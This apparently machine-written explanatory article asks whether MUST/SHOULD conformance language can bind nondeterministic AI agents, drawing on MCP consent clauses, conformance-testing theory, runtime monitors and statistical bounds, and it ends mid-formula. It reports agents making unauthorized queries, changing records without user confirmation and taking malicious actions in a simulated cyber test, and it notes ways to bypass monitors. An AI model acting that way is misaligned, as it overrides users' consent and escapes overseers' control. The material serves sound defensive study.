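# Can normative conformance language meaningfully constrain nondeterministic AI agents?

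## What does a MUST in a specification say about an AI agent?

Normative conformance language is the small set of words, chiefly MUST, SHOULD and MAY, that a technical specification uses to mark what a product has to do to conform. Engineers developed it for internet protocols, where programs written by people who have never met have to work together. Designers of protocols for AI agents have adopted it since 2024. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act through tools, for example to send a message, delete a file or query a database on a person's behalf. Some of the rules for agents cover message formats, as older internet rules do. Others cover conduct, such as the rule that an agent must get the user's consent before it acts.

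### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write many of the internet's core protocols and publish them as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), cited by engineers as RFC 2119, defines the terms. A MUST is an absolute requirement, and a MUST NOT is an absolute prohibition. A SHOULD is weaker. An implementer may have valid reasons to ignore it in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first. A MAY makes a feature optional, so one vendor can include it and another can leave it out, but products with and without the option MUST still be able to work together.

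Suppose a specification says, "An application MUST ask the user before it deletes a file." An application that deletes even one file without asking violates this rule, whatever its developer's reasons. If the rule said SHOULD instead, a developer whose agent cleans up a disk at night, when nobody is there to answer, could leave out the question and still conform, provided they had considered what might go wrong. If it said MAY, asking would be an optional feature.

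Bradner wanted authors to use these words sparingly, only where interoperation requires them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm is retransmission, because programs that keep resending lost data without restraint can clog a network for everyone. He ruled out using the words to impose a particular method on implementers when interoperation does not need it. Harm is the only one of these grounds that can justify a MUST in a consent rule, since a server can delete a file without the user's agreement and still interoperate. Bradner also warned that the security effects of ignoring a requirement can be very subtle, and he asked authors to explain them because most implementers had no part in the discussions behind the text.

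RFC 2119 says its key words are "often capitalized", which left it unclear for twenty years whether they had their defined meanings in lower case. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, specifies that they have those meanings only in capitals and keep their normal English sense in lower case. It adds that specifications need not use the key words at all, and that a lot of text without them is still normative. A lower-case "must" therefore lacks the defined meaning but may still be normative.

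### Conformance and enforcement

An implementation conforms to a specification when it satisfies every normative requirement that applies to it. A rule about what a web server must send doesn't apply to a browser, and a rule that begins "if the product stores passwords" doesn't apply to a product that stores none. Each requirement is formally addressed to a class of software, though only the software's developers can act on it.

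Conformance is harder to test for a SHOULD. A product that leaves one out for considered reasons still conforms, but a tester who notices the omission can't see whether the developer weighed the decision as Bradner asked.

A specification is also easy to confuse with the test suites, certificates and laws that can support it. A test suite is a set of checks, executable or manual, derived from the requirements. For the deletion rule, one check might be to request a file's removal, leave the resulting question unanswered, and see whether the file is gone. A product can pass every check and still break a requirement that no check covers. A certificate is a named body's statement that a product met stated requirements when the body assessed it, so it applies to a particular date and usually a particular version. A law binds people who never chose to adopt it, and a state can punish those who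 break it.

In *IETF Mission Statement*, Alvestrand (2004) described an IETF standard as an agreed account of how to do something, and said the IETF does not try to mandate its use or police it. Only developers who claim to follow the standard are expected to do it in the way described. Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, wrote that nobody can penalise a developer for violating a MUST, and that "you have to want to conform." In *Establishing the Protocol Police*, an April Fools' Day RFC, Grover (2021) set up a mock enforcement body and directed all reports of violations to /dev/null, where a Unix computer discards data.

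Yet most web software does follow the web's standards. Nottingham argues that this is because people who want to communicate have little choice. Anyone who wants a website has to make it work with browsers, and browser makers mostly document what they do in standards. Where no such need exists, people can ignore a specification, as they have ignored hundreds of RFCs. If that is right, developers are under pressure to meet the requirements that programs depend on to communicate, but not the requirement to get consent, because an agent that skips the user's permission can still communicate with its tools.

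Law can supply some of the missing pressure to conform to standards. Nottingham pointed to the World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility work, which became the basis of many regulations long after it began. He concluded that standards may sometimes be enforced after all, if regulators accept conformance to a well-reviewed and widely adopted standard as prima facie evidence that a product meets a legal requirement.

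### The parts of an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open specification for connecting language models to tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Each version is named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model and interacts with the user. A server is a program that offers tools and carries out the calls it receives. The host creates a client for each server to connect to it. Many of the protocol's rules apply to "clients", and because the host creates and manages them, its developers are responsible for implementing those rules.

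Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old drafts out of a shared folder. The host passes the request to the model, along with a list of tools fetched from the server. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a file-deletion tool and the file to delete. The file has not yet been changed. The host can forward the call at once or add an approval step, holding the call until the user allows or refuses it. Once the host forwards the call, the server deletes the file and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces either another call or a closing message to the user.

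The model only proposes actions, and the software around it carries them out. MCP's architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing "security policies and consent requirements." A server is badly placed to take over that duty because, by design, it should not be able to read the whole conversation, whose full history stays with the host. The server receives a message with the tool's name, the arguments, and some metadata about the protocol version and the client. No required field records whether a person approved the call, so the server receives the same message whether the user clicked "allow" or saw nothing.

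A server can reply to a call by requesting more input before it finishes, and its developers could use that request to ask the user a question. But the answer comes back through the host, which could return "accept" without ever showing the user the question.

### Why the same agent acts differently

An agent is nondeterministic: it can behave differently on two runs that start from the same input. The best-known cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software around it draws the next token at random with probability

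*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, sets how far the draw favours high scores. Imagine a moment at which only two continuations matter, one that starts a question to the user and one that starts the deletion, and the question's score is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1 the model goes straight to the deletion in about 12 runs out of 100. At 0.5 it does so in about 2. As the temperature approaches zero the highest score always wins.

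Even then some variation can remain, because computers round sums, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Companies that serve models process users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

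The agent's surroundings vary too. A search or a folder listing can return different results from one day to the next, and under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), even the set of tools a server offers MAY change over time. The July 2026 version adds that servers SHOULD list their tools in a consistent order. The stated purpose is better caching, but a consistent order also removes one accidental difference between the inputs of two runs.

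Updates can change an agent's behavior over longer periods. A company can replace the model without changing the product's name, and the host's developers can rewrite the instructions they give it. Runs a month apart may therefore differ even when runs a minute apart agree, and test results from before an update describe the previous system.

How much of this matters for consent depends on whether the host's code or the model asks the user for approval. If the host's code holds every tool call for approval, the model's randomness affects which calls it makes but not whether they need approval. If a developer instead instructs the model to check with the user before it deletes anything, whether the model asks also depends on random sampling.

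### What MCP's consent clauses bind

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has several statements about consent, which differ in how binding they are, whom they address and what the user agrees to. Its overview has a clause about tools in general, its tools page has two relevant recommendations, and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) has a rule for proxy servers, which stand between an agent and another company's service.

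| Sentence | Defined level | Who has to act | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview: hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" | None (lower case) | The host | Whether the agent may use a tool |
| Tools page: a human SHOULD always be in the loop, able to deny tool calls | SHOULD | Nobody named; in practice the host | Whether to stop a call |
| Tools page: clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on sensitive operations | SHOULD | The client, and so the host | Whether a sensitive operation goes ahead |
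| Authorization page: proxy servers "MUST obtain user consent for each dynamically registered client" | MUST | A proxy server with one fixed identity | Whether a client may connect |

The overview has the strictest wording but the least formal force. It adopts RFC 8174's rule that the key words have their special meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals", but does not capitalize them in the consent clause, which appears under "Key Principles". It also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It uses capitals for a milder recommendation, that implementers SHOULD build robust consent and authorization flows into their applications.

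A developer could argue from this that the clause requires nothing. One reply is that, under Leiba's qualification, text without key words can still be normative, and "must" in plain English expresses an obligation. The developer's argument is stronger, because it would be odd to add a capitalised SHOULD on consent flows if hosts already had an absolute duty to ask. The clause is also ambiguous about timing. "Before invoking any tool" could mean before every call or once for each tool. The neighbouring line, that users should understand a tool "before authorizing its use", fits the looser reading, under which a host can comply by asking once and remembering the answer.

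The wording looks settled. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), has the identical clause, and so does a Model Context Protocol overview from two weeks before the July 2026 release. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the project's list of differences between the two versions, has no entry on consent to tool calls. The older overview also said that users must approve servers' requests for output from the model, a feature that the July release marks for removal. The July text drops that rule, so somebody edited the list of principles but left the tool clause in lower case.

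The tools page uses the defined vocabulary, at the level of SHOULD, and the draft of the next Model Context Protocol version keeps the same words. A user who is able to deny a call has not necessarily consented to it. A host that displayed each deletion for five seconds beside a "cancel" button would let the user refuse without ever obtaining agreement. The recommendation to ask about "sensitive operations" comes closer to consent, but the page doesn't define "sensitive". A host also cannot safely let the server decide which operations are sensitive, because clients MUST treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. The page also doesn't specify the form of the interaction, which is consistent with Bradner's advice against imposing methods.

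The proxy rule is a real MUST that guards against a specific attack. This kind of proxy server uses one fixed identity with the outside service for every agent that connects through it. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may store a cookie and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the proxy, send the user a link, and gain access the user never granted. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a companion guide, specifies that the proxy's own consent page MUST identify the client by name, show the permissions it requests, and display the address that will receive the credentials. A tester could check each of these by looking at the page.

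But the rule governs a connection and doesn't apply to the tool calls that follow once the user has approved the client. It may also come to cover fewer clients, because it applies to "dynamically registered" ones, and the July 2026 version deprecates that method of registration in favour of another, keeping it for compatibility with older systems. The companion guide has one more MUST that is close to the running example. An application that offers one-click installation of a server on the user's own machine MUST show the exact command and get explicit approval before running it. That rule also applies before the agent makes its first call.

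MCP's absolute requirements on consent therefore cover who may connect and what may run at installation. For consent to the deletion itself, which is the act a user is most likely to regret, MCP's strongest keyword is SHOULD.

The specification could easily use a firmer word, but there are two reasons to doubt its value. First, an absolute rule about "any tool" covers every call in every run, while a tester sees a limited number of runs of an agent that may act differently on the next one. Second, a developer can leave out the approval step and the host will still exchange valid messages with every server it meets. Neither the server nor the IETF's vocabulary can make the host ask for approval. We would have to measure how many hosts do ask, and what share of MCP's requirements any test suite checks.

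## Does nondeterminism make a requirement untestable?

Nondeterminism does not, in principle, make a requirement untestable. Network protocols can also respond in more than one correct way, and computer scientists had a theory for testing such systems by the 1990s. Under that theory, one bad run proves that a product breaks a requirement, but no number of good runs fully proves that it meets one. For some requirements, including the rule on consent, developers can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the check in ordinary code outside the model.

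### Conformance when several answers are right

*Conformance Testing with Labelled Transition Systems* (Tretmans, 1999) describes both specifications and products as sets of states with labelled steps between them. A step can be an input the system receives, an output it produces, or an internal step that a tester cannot see. One example is a candy machine that takes a shilling and then either supplies liquorice or moves, unseen, into a state where it offers only chocolate. Two customers who do the same thing may therefore face different choices.

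His definition of conformance for systems with inputs and outputs goes by the name ioco, for input-output conformance. An implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* if, for every trace σ that *s* allows,

out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ).

Here "out(*i* after σ)" means the set of all outputs that *i* could produce next after the steps in σ, and ⊆ means that every member of the first set also belongs to the second. Every output the product could produce next must therefore be one the specification permits at that point, but the product doesn't have to be able to produce every permitted output. If a specification allows liquorice or chocolate, a machine that only ever supplies liquorice conforms.

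The theory, restated in *Time for Quiescence* (2025), also counts silence as an output. A machine that accepts the shilling and does nothing breaks the specification unless the specification permits silence. The theory also requires the product to accept any input at any time, which suits agents because users interrupt, change their minds and close windows halfway through.

This definition doesn't require two runs to match, and it contains no probabilities. A product violates the specification if it can produce a forbidden output at all, whether that output appears once in a million runs or every time. This agrees with RFC 2119, where a MUST is an absolute requirement with no tolerance.

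### The consent rule as a state machine

In a strict form, the running example reads, "A host MUST NOT send a deletion call to a server unless the user has approved that call." Four kinds of step matter: the host asks about deleting a file *f*, the user allows it, the user refuses it, and the host sends the deletion call. If the host handles one question at a time, a small state machine can express the whole rule.

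| Current state | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | ask(*f*) | Waiting for an answer about *f* |
| Waiting for an answer about *f* | allow(*f*) | Approved for *f* |
| Waiting for an answer about *f* | refuse(*f*) | Idle |
| Approved for *f* | delete(*f*) | Idle |

Any other deletion violates the rule. Steps that the table leaves out, such as searches and chat messages, don't change the state.

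This trace conforms: ask(draft 1), allow(draft 1), delete(draft 1), ask(draft 2), refuse(draft 2). The following trace does not conform, because the user agreed to one deletion and the host sent two: ask(draft 1), allow(draft 1), delete(draft 1), delete(draft 2). Its first three steps conform, but they return the machine to its idle state, where the specification permits no deletion.

An agent can vary widely without breaking the consent rule. It can phrase the question differently each time, start with either file, or delete neither. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that correctness in agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", because several responses to the same request may be equally acceptable. That makes it hard to specify an expected answer, but a tester of the consent rule only has to check whether the agent deleted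 a file without consent. Huo and colleagues recommend building on methods like this, which check relations that should hold in every run instead of comparing each output with a model answer.

The state machine also exposes an ambiguity in the requirement that has nothing to do with randomness. MCP's phrase "before invoking any tool" has a looser reading, which requires consent only once for each tool. Under that reading, the machine would stay in an approved state after the first "allow", and the second trace would conform. A tester has to know which reading applies before deciding whether the trace conforms.

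The tester also has to observe the host's exchanges with both the user and the server. The server doesn't receive the user's approvals, so its log for the second trace would show two ordinary deletions. The tester therefore has to act as the user as well as run the server, and combine the two records in chronological order.

### What passing and failing prove

An agent that asks the question properly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and skips it in the other doesn't conform. A tester who catches the bad run can stop there, because later good runs don't change the fact that the agent can skip the question. But a tester who tries the agent ten times will almost certainly see ten good runs, which don't show that the eleventh will be good.

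Tretmans built this asymmetry into his definition of a pass. A product passes a test only if every possible run of that test ends in a pass, so a tester would have to repeat each test, "theoretically even infinitely many times." An ideal test suite would pass all conforming products and no others, but Tretmans noted that in almost all practical cases it would be infinitely large. Testers therefore use suites that never fail a conforming product, and accept that some nonconforming products will pass.

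*Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) presents a method for building a finite test suite that catches every nonconforming product, provided that the specification and the product satisfy certain conditions and that the product's possible faults fall within a range fixed in advance. Nobody can list the possible faults of a large language model, as a tester might be able to do for a candy machine.

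Repeating runs requires an assumption too, which testers call fairness, that the system will eventually show everything it can do if they repeat a test often enough. This is reasonable for the agent that skips one question in 1,000, as long as each run carries the same independent risk. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so testers can use statistics to decide how many runs are enough. But the assumption fails if the agent skips the question only when a folder holds more than 500 files and the tester's folder holds ten, because even a million runs would not reveal the fault. The assumption also fails if the company replaces the model halfway through the test.

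There is good evidence that a single run is a poor guide. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero for both the agent and the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8% of tasks and completed many others only some of the time.

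Such inconsistency makes agent tests behave like flaky tests, which pass and fail without any change to the software. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer may then be unable to tell a real defect from an effect of random sampling. That distinction disappears for an absolute requirement, because if sampling can lead an agent to delete something without approval, the agent has a defect.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

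A tester samples some runs in advance, while a monitor is a program that follows every run as it happens and steps in before a forbidden action. Nondeterminism is much less of a problem for a monitor because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

Monitors are particularly suited to safety properties. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. For example, "no deletion without prior approval" is a safety property, and "the host eventually answers the user" is a liveness property.

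In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) then worked out what a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps taken so far and can only stop the program. Such a monitor has to judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs. It can't allow a bad step on the grounds that a later step might correct it, because the run might end first. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite time. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

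One of Schneider's examples is a rule that no message may be sent after the program has read a file. It needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no step for sending. The consent rule is similar, except that deletion is forbidden from the start and approval unlocks it. It satisfies his conditions because an unapproved deletion is visible in a single run, at a definite step, and a later apology or "allow" doesn't undo the violation.

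By contrast, a monitor or tester that relies on traces can't verify the requirement "the user understands what the agent is about to delete", however many runs it sees. Two users could see the same screen and click "allow" after the same four seconds, leaving identical traces, even if only one had read the file's name. A specification can require observable things that help people understand, such as a screen that shows the file's full name, but a host could meet all these requirements and the user might still not understand.

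Schneider also showed that wording can determine whether a rule is a safety property. A rule that nobody is denied a resource forever is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, they might still get access. With a maximum waiting time, it becomes a safety property. In an agent specification, "the host must eventually report a refused call" could likewise be changed to "the host must report a refused call within ten seconds", so that a tester with a clock could find a violation.

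Even so, not every safety property is enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block a tool call but can't stop ten seconds from elapsing. The consent rule can be enforced because it forbids an action that the host itself performs.

An agent can also be safe by doing nothing. Google's Sapien is a program that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against a policy written for each task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Sapien* that the program can prevent unauthorized calls but can't keep an agent working. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to abandon its task, no unauthorized call occurs and Sapien has nothing to block. An assistant that refuses every request to delete a file would always satisfy the consent rule,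 so anyone who tests for consent should also check that the agent still deletes what the user has approved.

### An approval step outside the model

A developer can tell an agent's model to ask before deleting. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an instruction like this makes some actions less likely but cannot stop one that the model proposes anyway. The paper distinguishes a check that the agent chooses whether to call from one that every action must go through.

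The second kind can be short. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software around a model, uses a function that decides whether to allow each proposed call, ask the user about it, or deny it. A host could build the consent rule on that pattern as follows.

```
function handle_tool_call(proposed):
    call = make_read_only_copy(proposed)

    try:
        decision = policy(call.tool, call.arguments)
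    on error:
        decision = DENY

    if decision == DENY:
        return "blocked"

    if decision == PROMPT:
        answer = ask_user(call)      # no answer counts as "refuse"
        if answer != "allow":
            return "refused"

    return send_to_server(call)      # the only route to a server
```

The policy function would return PROMPT for every deletion. The model's output enters at the top as data. It may be a sensible request, a mistake or the result of an attack, but it can't reach the last line without passing through the others.

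A developer can test this code without the model by using one script to propose a deletion and another to refuse it as the user would. If the test server receives nothing, the host passes. The developer can repeat the test with a user who never answers, with two deletions and only one approval, with a policy function that crashes, and with a proposal that changes while the user is reading it. Barring ordinary timing bugs, each test gives the same result every time. The code is also short enough for a reviewer to read in full, unlike a model's parameters. It might still contain bugs, but programmers have decades of experience in looking for them.

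However, this depends on the tester's access. From the outside, a host whose code holds every deletion for approval looks the same as one whose model nearly always asks for approval. To tell them apart, a tester needs to read the code or at least replace the model with a script. The result also depends on settings. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent pauses before it uses a sensitive tool and resumes only after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if that is configured. A test with automatic approval off would reveal little about a product whose users turn it on. Whether the hosts people use have an approval step at all is a separate, empirical question.

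### What the approval step leaves open

The function above encodes a choice about which calls should prompt the user, but its code can't justify that choice. MCP doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves the term "sensitive operations" undefined. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the need for confirmation depends on whether an action is reversible and how much risk the user will tolerate, neither of which software can infer from the user's request. Deleting a draft, for example, may be trivial if a copy exists but disastrous if not. A tester can check that the host follows a developer's list of sensitive tools, but passing that test doesn't show that the list is right. General-purpose tools are especially hard to classify. A tool that runs any command can list files or erase them, so its name alone doesn't show which calls are sensitive.

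The text on the screen also might not match the action. The host might sum up a call that removes 400 files as "tidy the workspace". If the specification requires the text to match the arguments that reach the server, a tester can catch this by comparing the two. It is harder to check that the server then does what the call describes. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as their documentation says, and a host that approves calls based on the documentation relies on the same assumption.

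Finally, an agent may be able to achieve the same effect without the deletion tool. It could overwrite a file with an empty one, or write a script that deletes the file and schedule it for midnight. A specification could cover these cases by forbidding the effect, for example "a host MUST NOT cause the loss of a user's data without approval", but then somebody has to recognise in advance which calls would cause a loss. A rule about effects is therefore harder to get around than a rule about a named tool, but also harder to test.

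### Two systems that enforce written rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE. It intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against a policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One of its rules for an airline's booking agent is very close to the running example:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
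    not UserConfirmed().
```

The rule denies any call to the booking tool if the user has not confirmed. To decide whether the user has confirmed, FORGE records messages, calls and results, and which of them may have influenced others.

The clearest result comes from a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. The policy required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. With only instructions to the model, none of 15 trials complied, and the agents made 40 unauthorized queries. With FORGE, all 15 trials complied and still reached the right answer, though they took about 67 seconds on average instead of 59. FORGE blocked 40 attempts in those trials, so the models themselves were no more likely to follow the policy. The approval was a formality, because it came from a tool and FORGE's message after each block told the agent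 to keep calling that tool until it returned an approval. A trace can therefore show that an approval came before a query, but not that anyone considered the request.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer service, using three commercial models that have since been superseded. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. FORGE blocked at least one call in about a tenth of the trials. In the retail trials, it blocked 27 calls because the user hadn't confirmed.

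The benchmark's own scoring would have missed some of these because it mostly grades the final state of the database, which is the same whether or not the agent asked first. Palumbo and colleagues found two runs that earned full marks even though the agent had changed a customer's address without getting confirmation. A test of consent therefore has to check the order of events.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts. The guarantee does not cover errors in the policy or actions that bypass the monitored software, such as sending data over a raw network connection. A language model can translate written rules into Datalog, but it may drop a condition, and FORGE would then enforce the faulty version. The airline rule also has a gap, because a confirmation anywhere earlier in the conversation satisfies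 it, even one about a different reservation. It works like the looser state machine, in which one "allow" covers everything after it. Under the stricter retail policy, an earlier confirmation counts only if it concerns the same order and matches the details of the call.

Reddy and colleagues took a simpler approach. They added four short checks that read the airline's database before a call could change it. Success with GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Success with the stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. In 78% of the failures they observed in the smaller model before adding the checks, the tools carried out the forbidden changes without an error message or any other sign of a problem.

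Their audit of the individual checks found that one was right all 161 times it blocked a call and accounted for nearly all the improvement. Another was right only 5% of the time. Code enforces a bad rule as consistently as a good one, so testers need to look for calls that were wrongly blocked as well as calls that should have been blocked. The checks also let a call through if they crashed. That makes sense for researchers who want to avoid false alarms, but it would violate a consent requirement, so the function above denies the call when its policy fails.

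The table below shows whether a trace can prove a violation of each of six sample requirements. "Yes" means it can, provided the trace records both what the user saw and what the server received.

| Sample requirement | Can a trace settle it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A host MUST NOT send a deletion call before the user approves that call | Yes | A forbidden step occurs at a definite point |
| The approval screen MUST show the tool's name and arguments exactly as the host will send them | Yes | A tester can compare the screen with the call |
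| A host MUST report a refused call to the user within ten seconds | Yes, if it records times | The violation is complete once the time runs out |
| A host SHOULD ask for confirmation on sensitive operations | Only in part | Someone has to define "sensitive", and a developer may have valid reasons for an exception |
| A host MUST eventually report a refused call to the user | No | The report could still come after the trace ends |
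| The user MUST understand what a call will do before approving it | No | Users who understand and users who don't can leave identical traces |

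## How many test runs would show that an agent complies?

If a host's code holds every deletion for approval, a few scripted tests and a careful reading of the code provide most of the evidence needed to show that it complies. If the model decides whether to ask for approval, a tester has to estimate its violation rate, the share of relevant runs in which it breaks the requirement. About 300 runs without a violation are enough to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%, but no number of runs can show that the rate is zero.

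### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times on tasks that involve deleting files, and it asks for approval every time. If its true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

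*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% describes the method rather than the agent. Whatever an agent's true rate, a tester who uses the method will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations in a million sensitive calls at that rate |
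|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |

An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% will commit about 1,000 violations in a million sensitive calls, and 3,000 test runs without a violation are barely enough to rule out a rate that high.

Laboratories sometimes report clean records from far fewer runs. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, followed by "dots", always-on agents that run on it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that dots had a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks that contained misleading hints. That is too few tasks to justify two decimal places, since the formula gives an upper bound of 2%. Dots also passed all 17 cases in which their permissions explicitly changed partway through a task, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%.

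In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, described this limit for flight-control software. They argued that testing cannot establish the reliability expected of it, on the order of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that reliability would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Agent testers have an easier task because they can run thousands of copies at once and might accept one violation in 100,000 calls.

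### When a few runs fail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and still did so in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled out using the internet. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

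Under an absolute rule, the two bad runs settle the matter. Someone who also wants to know the rate can start from 2/500, or 0.4%, but has to allow for luck. The upper bound is now the rate at which a tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing two violations or fewer:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ + 500*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁹ + 124,750*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁸ = 0.05.

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two violations, and the solution is about 1.25%. A million similar runs might therefore produce 4,000 violations, as the raw count suggests, or as many as 12,500.

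Small failure rates also add up for each user. If an agent asks for approval before 99% of deletions, the chance that it asks before every one of 100 deletions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Nearly two users in three would lose at least one file without being asked. To reduce that to one user in a hundred, the agent would have to ask 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes every call carries the same independent risk, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI gave dots chains of seven or twelve tasks, often with different permissions for each. It found moderate overreach, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of the shorter chains and 19.7% of the longer ones. If the risk per task were constant, the rate in the longer chains would have been about 14%. Some of the gap may be chance, but an agent that carries a mistaken permission from one task to the next would produce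 the same pattern.

### Stopping early, and inconclusive verdicts

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer is obvious early on. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in which a tester updates a score after each run and stops when it crosses one of two lines. The tester first chooses two rates to tell apart, for example an acceptable 0.1% and an unacceptable 1%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each result then changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier it is at 1% than at 0.1%:

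- a clean run adds ln(0.99 / 0.999), or about −0.009
- a violation adds ln(0.01 / 0.001), or about +2.303

The agent passes if the score falls to −2.944 and fails if it rises to +2.944, the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. A pass means only that its violation rate is acceptable. An agent with no violations passes after 326 runs. A single violation cancels about 254 clean runs, so an agent that commits one needs 581 runs in all to pass. An agent that commits two within the first 185 runs fails. If the money runs out while the score is between these two values, the tester should report an inconclusive result.

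*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing framework built around these three verdicts. It helps developers check whether an agent has become worse after they change its prompt, tools or model. Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed-size test needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-point drop in the success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Testing 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent on a leading model.

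Bhardwaj evaluated the framework on five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), using 7,605 runs that cost $227. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. Another technique condenses each trace into a short list of numbers, a "behavioral fingerprint", and compares these between versions. It had an 86% chance of detecting changes that comparing pass rates could not detect. Several kinds of test can also use recorded traces instead of new runs.

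These savings are of limited use for testing consent. A 10-point drop would be a disaster for an agent that deletes files. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, with the same chances of error, would take about 26,000 runs of each version by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A change in an agent's fingerprint may also be harmless, such as when the agent lists files in a different order. Recorded traces are better for testing consent because a program can check whether each deletion followed an approval. But they cover only the version that produced them, so they can't show what a new model will do.

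### Contracts with a probability in them

Behavioural contracts build the violation rate into the definition of compliance. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, divide an agent's obligations into hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. At each turn *t*, C_hard(*t*) and C_soft(*t*) are the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies a contract over a session that ends at turn *T* if, given that the contract's preconditions hold at the start,

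P[C_hard(*t*) = 1 for every *t* from 0 to *T*] ≥ *p*, and

P[whenever C_soft(*t*) < 1 − *δ*, C_soft(*t′*) ≥ 1 − *δ* for some *t′* from *t* to min(*t* + *k*, *T*)] ≥ *p*.

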